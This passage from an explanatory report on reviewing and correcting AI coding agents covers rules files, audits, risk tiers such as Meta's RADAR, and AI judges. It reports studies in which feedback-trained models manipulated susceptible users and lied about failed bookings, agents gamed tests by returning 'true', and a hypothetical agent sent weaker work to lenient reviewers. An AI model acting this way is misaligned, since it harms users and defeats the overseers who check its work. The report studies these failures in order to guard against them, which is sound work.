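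In Xu and Malkin's study of survey answers on Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the responses were then of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Their main check would miss someone who asks a model which of two outputs is better and clicks on its choice, because that person pastes nothing.

AI-generated responses are also getting harder to detect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues improved detection. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from online workers reported seeing AI-generated answers, and about 14% of those 44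 kept them without special treatment.

AI-written labels can even make a dataset look more reliable. Suppose two workers each judge 80% of outputs correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of accept-or-reject verdicts. If each copies 80% of their verdicts from the same model, which is also right 80% of the time, they will agree on about 88%. Their accuracy has not changed, but for most outputs the firm has recorded the same model's opinion twice. If that model has the same blind spots as the one in training, the copied labels will not reveal them.

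Review records can also contain AI-written feedback. AI reviewers wrote nearly a quarter of the comments in Chen and Stratton's sample. A firm can filter out comments from known AI accounts, but not those that an engineer copies from an AI and posts under her own name. Such a comment still reflects her judgement if she checked it first. Otherwise, the firm may train its agent on another model's unchecked output and count it as an expert correction. Asking reviewers to mark AI-drafted comments and say whether they checked them would let the firm distinguish the two when it later turns the record into training data.

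### Deliberate manipulation of ratings

Some people give false ratings on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes user feedback as occasionally adversarial. A person might give false ratings to make a model behave harmfully or to make a competitor's product look worse. Inside a firm, a manager whose bonus depends on the agent's approval rate has a reason to encourage approvals.

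Low response rates give a small group a lot of influence. If 20 accounts in the earlier example add false thumbs-up ratings, they are only 0.2% of users but supply 9% of ratings. The weighted failure rate falls from 25% to 21%, because each thumbs-up counts five times as much as a thumbs-down. A firm can limit how much any one account contributes and compare the ratings with answers from randomly chosen users, whom a small group cannot easily outnumber.

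### Models that treat susceptible users differently

Training on approval can also cause harm when nobody is trying to manipulate the system. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users described a harmful desire, such as wanting to take drugs, and some rewarded the model for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

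The model still gave harmful answers to susceptible users, even though they were a small share of all users, because it could identify them from their descriptions. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer scores +1 with them and −1 with everyone else, while a safe answer scores 0. Giving everyone the harmful answer would score 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average. Giving it only to susceptible users would score +0.02, slightly better than never giving it, so training favours targeting them.

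Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. In the experiments with that share, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in a simulated booking service the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

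Williams and colleagues used no real users, and their models had at most 27 billion weights. Later events have made the general concern more credible. OpenAI trained its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings, though nobody showed that the update singled out susceptible people. Meta trained a model partly to earn "Love" reactions and reported 28% more of them in live tests. This shows that users liked the answers more, but not that the answers were better for them.

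*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings from real conversations and found that those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where the distortion seemed to have happened, ratings were well below average for value judgements and actions, but still above average for beliefs. People may regret what a model led them to do, but someone who has adopted a false belief has little reason to mark the model down.

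Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. A coding agent may have access to its reviewer's name and past comments, which are often stored with the code. If a firm trains an agent on approvals, the agent could in principle learn to send less careful work to people who approve quickly. None of these studies tested that, but a firm could reduce the risk by assigning reviewers only after the agent has finished and by keeping their review histories out of its context.

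## Turning one correction into lasting behaviour

Even if the right reviewer sees all of an agent's work and corrects it accurately, the agent may make the same mistake again next month, as one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described. An agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, so a correction made only in conversation is lost when the conversation ends. Andrikopoulos compares this to changing a setting on a running computer without saving it, so the next restart erases the change.

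A *lasting correction* changes later outputs as well as the current one. It should apply to the right cases without harming others, and the firm should be able to withdraw it when it is out of date.

Suppose the invented team's web shop has two internal interfaces (sets of functions that other code can call) for looking up a customer's address. In March, the firm replaced the old one, AddressBook, with CustomerProfile. Nobody updates AddressBook's data any more, so code that calls it still runs without errors but may send a parcel to the customer's previous home. The agent keeps writing code that calls AddressBook, perhaps because hundreds of older files do. One program, the migration tool that copies old records to CustomerProfile, must keep using AddressBook until December. A lasting correction would direct the agent to use CustomerProfile in new code, leave the migration tool unchanged,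 and expire once the firm deletes AddressBook.

### Five routes for the same correction

The team could correct the agent's habit in five ways. The costs below are rough guesses for a mistake of this size.

| Route | How it works | Cost and speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the output | A reviewer replaces the call in one pull request | Minutes, every time | The next pull request contains the same call |
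| Rules file or memory | The agent reads an instruction before it starts | Minutes to write, and extra reading in every later run | The agent overlooks or misapplies the instruction |
| Automated check | A program rejects new calls to AddressBook | Hours to write, almost nothing to run | The check misses calls that take an unexpected form |
| Test case | The firm adds a task that the agent fails if it uses old addresses | Hours to write, plus the cost of running the agent | The test reveals the mistake but does not prevent it |
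| Retraining | Corrected examples change the model's weights | Weeks, many examples and access to the weights | Other behaviour changes too |

If 20 pull requests a week need an address and the agent calls AddressBook in half of them, reviewers have ten calls to fix. At six minutes each, editing the output takes the team an hour a week until the agent stops making these calls.

A sentence in the rules file takes effect on the next run, but it only makes the right choice more likely. If the agent follows it 95% of the time, one pull request a week will still call AddressBook. Andrikopoulos therefore recommends putting a rule into prose only when nothing stricter can enforce it. His first choice is a type system, which can stop wrong code from compiling, and his second is an automated test.

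The automated check would reject any new call to AddressBook outside the migration tool's folder, whoever wrote it, but it might miss code that reads AddressBook's database directly. A test case can catch both because it checks the result. In the test, the agent has to print a delivery label for a customer who moved in April, and fails if the label shows the old address.

Retraining suits preferences that are hard to write down, but it is a poor way to teach a fact that stops being true in December, because the firm would have to train the model again to remove it.

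The written rule and the check work well together because the rule prevents most of the wasted attempts that might occur with the check alone, when the agent writes the wrong call, fails the check and starts again.

### Editing the answer or asking for a change

Even fixing a single output can take several tries. When people give feedback in conversation, a model may break something that was correct, ignore the feedback, or fix the error they pointed out but make new ones later. For example, the agent might switch to CustomerProfile but still read the result as if it were in AddressBook's format.

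Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tested an alternative in which the person edits the mistake directly in the model's answer and deletes whatever depended on it. The model then continues from the corrected text. They compared this with ordinary conversation, using five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on tasks in mathematics, science, coding and logic. To run the experiments at scale, they simulated the expert with software. On most tasks, a model that had the right answer wrote a critique without revealing that answer, and another model turned the critique into an edit.

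In-place feedback did better on every benchmark. For two of the models, Choi and colleagues also tried a halfway version in which the model received the edited answer in a new message but could still see the whole conversation. The figures are the share of questions each model had answered correctly by the last turn.

| Model and questions | First answer | Conversation | Edited answer in a new message | In-place feedback |
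|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (4 billion weights), GPQA | 6% | 27% | 52% | 53% |
| Qwen (7 billion), GPQA | 10% | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemma, hard mathematics | 49% | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen, hard mathematics | 55% | 86% | 86% | 93% |

For Gemma on GPQA, nearly all of the benefit came from making the edit in the right place. For Qwen on mathematics, the edit alone did not help, and the gain came from removing the old mistakes from the model's context. In the logic puzzles, too, models applied fewer of the requested corrections as conversations grew longer.

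In one check on the mathematics problems, only 41% of the simulated expert's edits were appropriate, so a real expert might get more out of the method. But the models were small, and most commercial providers do not let customers edit an answer and have the model continue from it. A developer can do something similar by correcting the file herself and opening a new session, though nobody in this study tested that.

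Choi and colleagues also had 15 people who had written scientific papers refine AI summaries of papers they knew. Participants rated in-place feedback above conversation on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue. With conversation, they had to reread the whole text after every change. They gave the highest ratings to a mode that offered both methods, and some restructured the text through messages and then polished it with edits. Each participant had only one 90-minute session, and nobody measured whether the summaries were better.

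### Comments tied to lines of code

A comment can also fail because the model searches for the fault in the wrong place. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, gave seven models the same requested changes both as a plain list and as comments attached to a line number and a quotation of the line. The 36 tasks were artificial programs in R, a language for statistics, and ranged from under 10 lines to over 1,000.

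Four of the five models that Lamberti ran on his own computer made the changes correctly more often with attached comments, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Three models did not become more accurate:

- Gemma 3 kept returning the whole program when the instructions for large files asked for separate edits, so it failed with either kind of comment.
- Claude Opus was already correct every time.
- Claude Sonnet appeared to get worse, from 99.4% to 94.9%, but most of the difference came from a scoring program that overlooked some of its edits. With a more tolerant scorer, there was no significant change.

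The two Claude models gave shorter answers on files longer than 100 lines, which lowered the estimated cost of an edit by 20% for Opus and 46% for Sonnet. On smaller files, the estimated cost rose by 14% for Opus and hardly changed for Sonnet.

The quoted line seems to matter most. Adding it to the plain list raised one model's success rate by 50 percentage points, while adding only line numbers made no clear difference for any model. But a wrong quotation could also mislead models. When Lamberti moved the quotation and line number about five lines away, one model's success rate fell from 94% to zero, even though the comment still described the right code. Sonnet's fell by about 60 points. Opus stayed correct but wrote nearly five times as much.

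Lamberti developed the tool he tested. His programs also contained many lines that looked alike, which probably made exact pointers more useful than they would be in ordinary code. He estimates that attaching a comment takes a reviewer about five seconds once she has found the fault, so trying it would take little time.

A lasting correction should not rely on line numbers, because the line a reviewer pointed to in June may have moved by July. A rule that names AddressBook will still make sense after the file has changed.

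### Whether instruction files help

Many coding agents automatically read a rules file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public code projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files. The tests used 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written their own file, and 300 tasks from an older benchmark whose projects had none. The agents also generated files for both sets.

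| File | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, older benchmark | −0.5% | +20% |
| AI-written, new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written, new tasks | +2.4% | About +19% |

The paper's text gives 19% as the maximum, but 19% is the average, and the paper's cost table shows a 42% rise for one model. None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones.

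The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Descriptions of how a project was organised did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

These results are limited evidence about a rule like the one against AddressBook, because the researchers used tests to judge whether an agent had succeeded. Code that calls a retired interface can pass its tests, so a rule that stopped every such call might leave the success rate unchanged. The researchers had also used a model to rewrite the new tasks as precise specifications, which may have left less for a rules file to add. They advise developers to limit the file to specific requirements that the project's other documents leave out.

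In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) compared agents given no context file, the whole file in every session, or a set of documents they could look up when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53%, 56% and 56% of its attempts respectively, and Codex in 59%, 57% and 53%. These differences could easily be chance. With only 17 tasks, the experiment would have failed to detect even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time. Khatri also examined attempts that nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents lacked engineering skill rather than facts about the project. In one case, an agent built the requested optimisation but introduced a bug.

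One instruction did seem to save time. The file for a project called opshin included a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished about 23% sooner. This was a chance finding from five tasks and not statistically significant.

Other evidence on cost is also mixed. Andrikopoulos cites an experiment by Lulla and colleagues on 124 pull requests, in which agents with an AGENTS.md file had a 28.6% lower median running time and produced 16.6% less output. The difference may depend on what the files contain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a short, project-specific command can save more work than it adds if it prevents failed attempts. A firm can test its file by running its own typical tasks with and without it, and counting broken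 conventions as well as failed tests.

### Finding the cause before changing a rule

If the agent calls AddressBook despite the rule, it may not have read it, perhaps because the rule was in another project's file. In that case, adding a second, more strongly worded rule won't help.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating policies and is designed to let people trace a wrong result to its cause. For each policy, a language model answers several yes-or-no questions about the contract, such as whether it covers information disclosed orally. A conventional program then combines the answers using a fixed formula, so people can change either the questions or the formula without changing the other.

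Malik and colleagues report three cases in which reviewers were unhappy with a result. The last column shows a similar problem with the automated check for AddressBook.

| What went wrong | What reviewers did | Similar problem with the AddressBook check |
|---|---|---|
| A question asked whether a contract required people to mark information as confidential "at the time of disclosure", a condition nobody had intended | Reworded the question | The check rejects a comment that merely mentions AddressBook |
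| The answers were right, but the formula combined them too broadly | Simplified the formula and tested it on several kinds of clause | The check also blocks the migration tool |
| The rule worked as intended, but the clause needed no action in that particular contract | Recorded an exception and left the rule alone | An engineer needs AddressBook once, to investigate a lost parcel |

If the reviewers had rewritten the rule in the third case, it might have missed the same clause in a later contract where the clause mattered. Recording an exception in the second case would have left the rule producing false alarms.

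In a test on 95 policies and five contracts, PolicyGuard's decisions were right 93% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain prompt to the same model. For 97% of decisions, it gave the same answer in all ten runs. The test covered only one company's contracts. The researchers chose the three cases as examples, and they do not report how often reviewers found the true cause or how long it took. Still, contracts are more like the specifications and reports that many other engineers check than code is, so the approach may be useful outside software.

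If a rules file tells an agent not to call AddressBook, an engineer can check the session record to see whether the agent read the rule, then run the same task with and without it. If the agent calls AddressBook equally often either way, the rule may be badly worded or placed, or the agent may be copying calls in the old code. If the rule stops the calls in new files but not in old ones, the old code is the more likely cause.

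### How corrections fail as they accumulate

A rule that works alone can conflict with others once there are many of them. Suppose one engineer tells the agent to get every address from CustomerProfile and another tells it not to connect the invoicing code to any new service. An agent that needs an address for an invoice cannot obey both. Conflicting settings in ordinary software often produce an error message, but Andrikopoulos notes that conflicting instructions just make a model's output less predictable. He recommends keeping each rule in one place and strengthening it if the mistake returns, rather than adding a second copy that may later differ from the first.

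Some rules are broader than their writers intended. After the double charge, a hurried engineer might write "never retry a failed request", and the agent would stop retrying requests for product pictures, which are harmless to repeat. Andrikopoulos suggests making a rule general enough to prevent at least two different future errors, but not so general that it becomes a platitude. A rule such as "do not use retired interfaces" is useless unless the agent can find out which interfaces the firm has retired.

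Rules also go out of date. If the firm replaces CustomerProfile next year and forgets to update the rule, the correction will lead the agent to use a retired interface.

A long list of rules may be hard to follow in full. If 30 rules apply to a task and the agent follows each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of them only 0.98³⁰ = 55% of the time. Andrikopoulos argues that the problem is worse because every added rule makes the others less effective, and he cites research showing that models use information less reliably in long texts. Gloaguen and colleagues, however, found that a file's length had no significant effect on success. Their developer-written files averaged 641 words and none was much longer than 2,000, so files well beyond that length could still cause trouble. They also measured success by passing tests, which doesn't show whether the agent followed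 every rule.

Retraining can repair one behaviour and damage another, because the same weights affect both. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT became worse at some standard language tasks, including translation from French, after training on human feedback. Mixing in some text of the kind used in the original training greatly reduced the decline.

An average score can hide the damage retraining does to other tasks. Suppose a firm has 200 test tasks, ten of which involve addresses. Before retraining, the agent passes two of those ten and 171 of the other 190. Afterwards it passes all ten but only 165 of the others. The total rises from 173 to 175, even though the agent now fails at least six tasks it used to pass. To find these losses, the firm has to compare results task by task, and repeat the runs to see which losses are real.

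### Keeping rules correct

A firm can prevent much of this by storing a little more than the rule itself:

| Part of the record | Entry for the retired interface |
|---|---|
| Rule | Get customer addresses from CustomerProfile, not AddressBook |
| Exception | The migration tool |
| Owner | The team that runs CustomerProfile |
| Reason | AddressBook's data are out of date since March, and on 9 June a parcel went to an old address |
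| Expiry | Review on 15 December, or when the firm deletes AddressBook if that is sooner |
| Regression tests | Print a label for a customer who moved in April, and run the migration tool |

The owner decides what happens when two rules conflict. The reason for a rule helps later readers judge whether it still makes sense, since that judgement often depends on local knowledge that nobody has written down elsewhere. Andrikopoulos adds that models apply a rule better to new situations when they are given the reason for it, though he provides no measurements.

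On the expiry date, the owner should review the rule rather than delete it automatically. A rule that works perfectly can look useless, because the mistake it prevents never appears. Andrikopoulos suggests counting how often the risky situation arises. If the agent still writes code every week that needs addresses, the rule may be preventing many mistakes. The owner can remove the rule if nobody has used AddressBook since the firm deleted it.

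*Regression tests* check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The delivery label tests whether the correction still applies where it should, and the migration tool tests whether it harms other work. A more demanding test, which Andrikopoulos calls a challenge trial, uses tasks designed to provoke the mistake, written by someone who has not seen the rule's exact wording. Agents attempt these tasks with and without the rule. In his early trials, one rule eliminated failures on a kind of task that agents had consistently failed, whereas tests based on the rules themselves found nothing. He has not yet published the full results.

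The number of runs needed depends on how common the mistake is. If the agent calls AddressBook in half of its runs without the rule, ten clean runs with it are strong evidence that the rule works, since they would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. If the agent makes the mistake in 5% of runs, ten clean runs would happen 60% of the time even if the rule did nothing, and it would take 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Running a short coding task 59 times is practical. A structural engineer may be able to search AI-drafted reports automatically for references to a withdrawn design standard, but she would need far more time to judge 59 complete reports.

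Once an automated check catches the mistake reliably, the owner can shorten the written rule or remove it from the file the agent reads. Andrikopoulos advises keeping the old rule and its reason in an archive, so an engineer who sees the same kind of mistake again does not have to work out the correction from scratch.

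## Deciding what people check and what AI checks for them

When corrections last, reviewers do not have to catch the same mistake twice, but someone still has to decide which of the agent's new outputs to read. The hypothetical team has 640 pull requests a week. It can read them all in a hurry, which makes its approvals weak evidence, or read some properly and leave the rest unread. The second option is defensible only if some outputs do not need a human reader.

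### Whether a person must read every change

Newman and colleagues name two organisations whose guidelines require human review of every pull request: OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system. They write that both cite security and the need for human responsibility. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers let agents act with the developer's full permissions and very little oversight.

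Debian's rule is less strict than that summary suggests. In August 2026 its developers voted on eight proposals, which ranged from a ban on AI-assisted contributions to permission with conditions. They preferred the winning text, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), to the ban by 287 to 115. Under that text, contributors should understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, and they are responsible for the result. No second reviewer is required, so the only person who reads a change may be the one who asked an AI to write it.

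One reason for people to read every change is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones are dangerous. The payment retry looked routine, and a system that sorted changes by appearance would probably have let it through. A person who has read a change can also answer for it. But requiring everyone to read everything does not give them more time for review, and an engineer who approves a change after 20 seconds is formally responsible for it but has not read it well enough to answer for it.

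StrongDM, a security software company, takes the opposite view. Its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), states in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that people on his AI team must neither write nor review code. The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true". The team now writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the code so that agents cannot rewrite them. A model then estimates what share of the scenario runs would satisfy a user. The team also built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these, including failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the real services.

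This method could catch the double charge more reliably than a tired reviewer if someone had built an imitation payment service that sometimes takes the money and then fails to respond. Knowing to build it that way requires the same local knowledge as a good review, but the firm would need to apply that knowledge only once. McCarthy gives no figures for faults or outages, so outsiders cannot judge how well the method works.

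Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects to StrongDM's approach on legal grounds, arguing that it inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does and that existing regulation is not ready for it. Practitioners also disagree about who would be responsible. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports on a survey that asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who had requested the change and 14% chose the person who had approved it.

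Some firms fall between these positions and choose what people review according to risk. One is CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and sponsored the survey. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person has to review that engineer's changes until their record improves. This approach is still unusual, or at least rarely reported, since 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging.

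Selecting by risk gives engineers more time to review the payment code because they spend less on spelling fixes. But the firm has to get the selection right. At the company that He and colleagues studied, revert rates stayed flat as human review decreased, but the unread changes were not a random sample.

### Dividing the hours

A firm can select changes for human review by their risk, by whether an AI reviewer is unsure about them, or at random. The invented team could combine all three:

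| Group | Pull requests a week | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk changes | 120 | 36 | 72 |
| Lower-risk changes that an AI reviewer is unsure about | 80 | 24 | 32 |
| Random audit of the rest | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Merged without a human reader | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 640 | | 128 |

This brings utilisation down to 128/160 = 0.8 and gives the riskiest changes longer reviews than before, but there is still a shortage of experts. The two engineers who know the payment service have 16 review hours a week between them, which is enough to give 36 minutes to only 26 payment changes.

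### Risk tiers at Meta

The simplest way to define high-risk changes is to list the parts of the system where a mistake would do most damage. CodeRabbit's chief executive would send changes to payment logic, access rights, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Many firms seem to leave this judgement to individuals. In the survey Kerner describes, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

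Meta uses a more elaborate system called RADAR. The company had a strong reason to build it, because the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year while the share that got a review within 24 hours fell. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how a change written by Meta's coding agent can merge without a human reader:

1. The type of task must have a good record. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents (failures in live systems), few reverts and few rejections by people.
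2. The change must not touch certain kinds of code, such as open-source code.
3. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the task's record, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes can continue.
4. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a possible logic error, sends the change to a person.

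Approved changes then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. The standard limit is stricter for code that people write, and only the safest 5% qualify. Some automated edits skip the third and fourth steps because a conventional program makes them the same way every time, so Meta can vet the program once.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the use of the risk score with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be (0.6/0.1) / (0.4/0.9) = 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But the score would still miss 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

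RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. A large firm can therefore merge many changes without human review and have few incidents among them. However, the low rates do not prove that the AI reviewer is as good as a person, because Meta chose these changes for being safe. If a risk score divided all changes into two equal halves, and the safer half contained 2% of the incidents, its incident rate would be 1/49 of the other half's even if neither half was reviewed.

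Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random. They report that safety remained stable after Meta relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but they give only overall rates, not separate figures for before and after. They also claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible for a reduction. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took over four times as long. Meta handles enough changes to settle the main question by sending a random share of RADAR-approved changes to human reviewers as well and counting the serious faults they find.

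A firm needs a long record of changes and incidents to train a risk score like Meta's, and few teams of 20 have such a record. Structural engineers have even less data, because failures are rare and may appear decades after the design.

### What a random audit can establish

To estimate how many faults are getting through, an audit has to sample at random from the changes that would otherwise go unread. If engineers instead picked changes that looked suspicious, they would probably find more faults but could not calculate the overall rate.

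Suppose the auditors find no faults in n changes. The highest fault rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Audits without a fault | Fault rate is probably below | Review hours | Time at 60 audits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 24 | 1 week |
| 300 | 1% | 120 | 5 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 | 50 weeks |

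Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much harm a fault would do. With 380 unread changes a week, 1% could mean nearly four faulty ones. That may be tolerable for internal tools whose faults are easy to reverse, but not for payments.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take almost a year. By then the firm would probably have changed its model, its rules file or both, so the early audits would no longer apply to the system in use. For very rare but severe faults, a firm therefore has to rely on other protections, such as releasing changes gradually and being able to undo them quickly.

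Finding one fault in 300 audits raises the upper limit on the fault rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every fault. If they notice 70%, 300 clean audits show only that the rate is below about 1.4%. If none of them knows the payment service, they may miss every fault like the retry, however many changes they read.

Audits are even less practical when each check takes longer. At two days per report, a structural engineer would need 600 working days to audit 300 AI-drafted reports.

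### How confident errors escape

Escalation means that an AI reviewer handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. It works well if the model's mistakes are mostly among the cases it is unsure about. In the invented team, the AI reviewer sees the 520 lower-risk changes each week. Suppose 26 of them are faulty:

| AI reviewer's verdict | Changes | Faulty | Share faulty |
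|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Confident that the change is sound | 440 | 10 | 2.3% |

Reading the 80 uncertain changes is a good use of time, because each is almost nine times as likely to be faulty as a confident one. But engineers who read only those 80 won't see the other ten faults, even if they make no mistakes.

The AI reviewer can let faulty changes through without being overconfident. If it is 97.7% sure of each of the 440 verdicts and right about 97.7% of them, its confidence is exactly as high as it should be, and ten faulty changes still get through. Asking it to escalate more changes would catch some of them, but people would have to do many more reviews.

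Missing local knowledge creates a worse problem. A model with no information about the payment service's odd behaviour has no basis for lowering its confidence in a tidy retry, even though that behaviour makes the code wrong. Random audits help because they do not depend on the model's confidence. If the team audits 60 of the 440 confident cases in a given week, it has about a 77% chance of including at least one of the ten faulty changes.

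### Using disagreement between models

A firm can have several models judge the same cases and send those on which they disagree to a person, instead of relying on one model's stated confidence. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. The task was to label each thing a tutor said with one of 29 teaching moves, or none. The models followed a codebook, a set of written definitions and examples that serves much the same purpose as a rules file.

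Six models from six companies first labelled 6,595 remarks using an early version of the codebook. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark with the formula

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where n is the number of models and p is the share that chose a particular label. D is 0 when all the models choose the same label and 1 when each chooses a different one. With six models, a five-to-one vote gives 0.25 and an even split between two labels gives 0.39.

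Two education experts then helped improve the codebook in three ways. In the first, they checked and edited changes proposed by a model. In the second, they answered a model's questions about unclear rules, without seeing the disputed remarks. In the third, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained her choices. A model used the experts' answers or explanations to rewrite the codebook. The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models label 4,032 other remarks and comparing the results with the experts' agreed labels.

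| Codebook | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's proposals | 0.9 | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 3.0 | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300, by their estimate | 57.8% |

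(The ranges cover different ways of combining the experts' input with the existing text.)

The comparison between three hours and 300 overstates the time saved. The same two experts had finished the six-month project before they tried the three methods, so their short explanations drew on what they had learned from it. The 300 hours also produced the labels for the test. Someone new to the task might have explained the disputed cases much worse.

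The experts also used the three methods in the same order, with labelling last, and labelling led to changes in more of the codebook than most versions of the other methods did. None of the codebooks compared came from experts who had labelled randomly chosen remarks. The study is therefore good evidence that a few hours of informed explanation can improve written rules, but weaker evidence that choosing cases by disagreement made those hours so productive.

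For an engineering firm, the most useful finding is that editing worked poorly. Asking an expert to approve AI-written additions to a rules file takes less than an hour, but in this study it achieved almost nothing. Without information about which side of a disputed case is right, a model's proposal can only be a guess, and an expert who reads a neat proposal may not think of the cases it gets wrong. The experts found labelling the least mentally demanding of the three methods. They scored answering questions highest for effort, but also highest for making them think of distinctions they had not considered before. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with code or engineering reports.

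Models can also make the same error, which checking for disagreement won't reveal. He, Zhou and colleagues divided the labels into three groups by how much the models disagreed when using them. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the early codebook scored 0.30 for the group with the most disagreement and 0.66 for the group with the least. The best new codebook raised these scores to 0.57 and 0.73. Even the labels that the models mostly agreed on were far from reliable, so a firm that escalated only disputed cases would miss many mistakes.

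Using models from different companies helps to some extent. In earlier trials, models from different companies differed from each other much more than models from the same company did. Telling a model to imitate a particular expert made little difference. Three copies of the same model with different instructions may therefore add little more than one copy.

### AI critics and AI judges

A model can help with review in two roles. An *AI critic* points out possible faults, and a person decides whether they are real. An *AI judge* gives a verdict or score that the firm uses directly. Meta's AI reviewer does both, writing comments for human reviewers and accepting or rejecting changes for RADAR. The difference matters when the model is wrong, because a faulty change that a judge approves can go straight into the product, while a critic's false alarm only takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's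 time.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 from 2024, was an early model for critiquing code. To train it, people inserted bugs into code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors worked with CriticGPT, together they caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The code samples were short, so the experiment did not test whether a critic can follow a change through a large project.

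Three problems affect judges in particular:

- **Limited accuracy.** In the GDPval study, the automated grader agreed with experts almost as often as they agreed with one another, but matching people who often disagree is a modest standard.
- **Self-preference.** A judge may favour work by its own model over equally good work by others, perhaps because the style is familiar. A firm can measure this by having experts and the judge compare the same pairs of outputs. If experts choose the judge's own model half the time and the judge chooses it 60% of the time, the difference of ten points is bias.
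- **Shared errors.** A judge that lacks the same knowledge as the author will approve the author's mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs of this when their model did worse at recognising repairs of errors that it could not fix without help.

Suppose 40 of the agent's 400 changes are faulty and an AI reviewer catches 80% of faults, so eight get through. If half of the faults come from gaps in knowledge that the agent and the reviewer share, and the reviewer catches none of those but still catches 80% of the rest, 24 get through. Adding more reviewers with the same gaps cannot bring the number below 20.

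In the survey Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Among respondents to Newman and colleagues' questions about AI review, 55% had run several passes or agents on a pull request, or had seen others do so. They rated this among the most helpful ways to improve AI review, though some interviewees noticed that the agents found the same problems.

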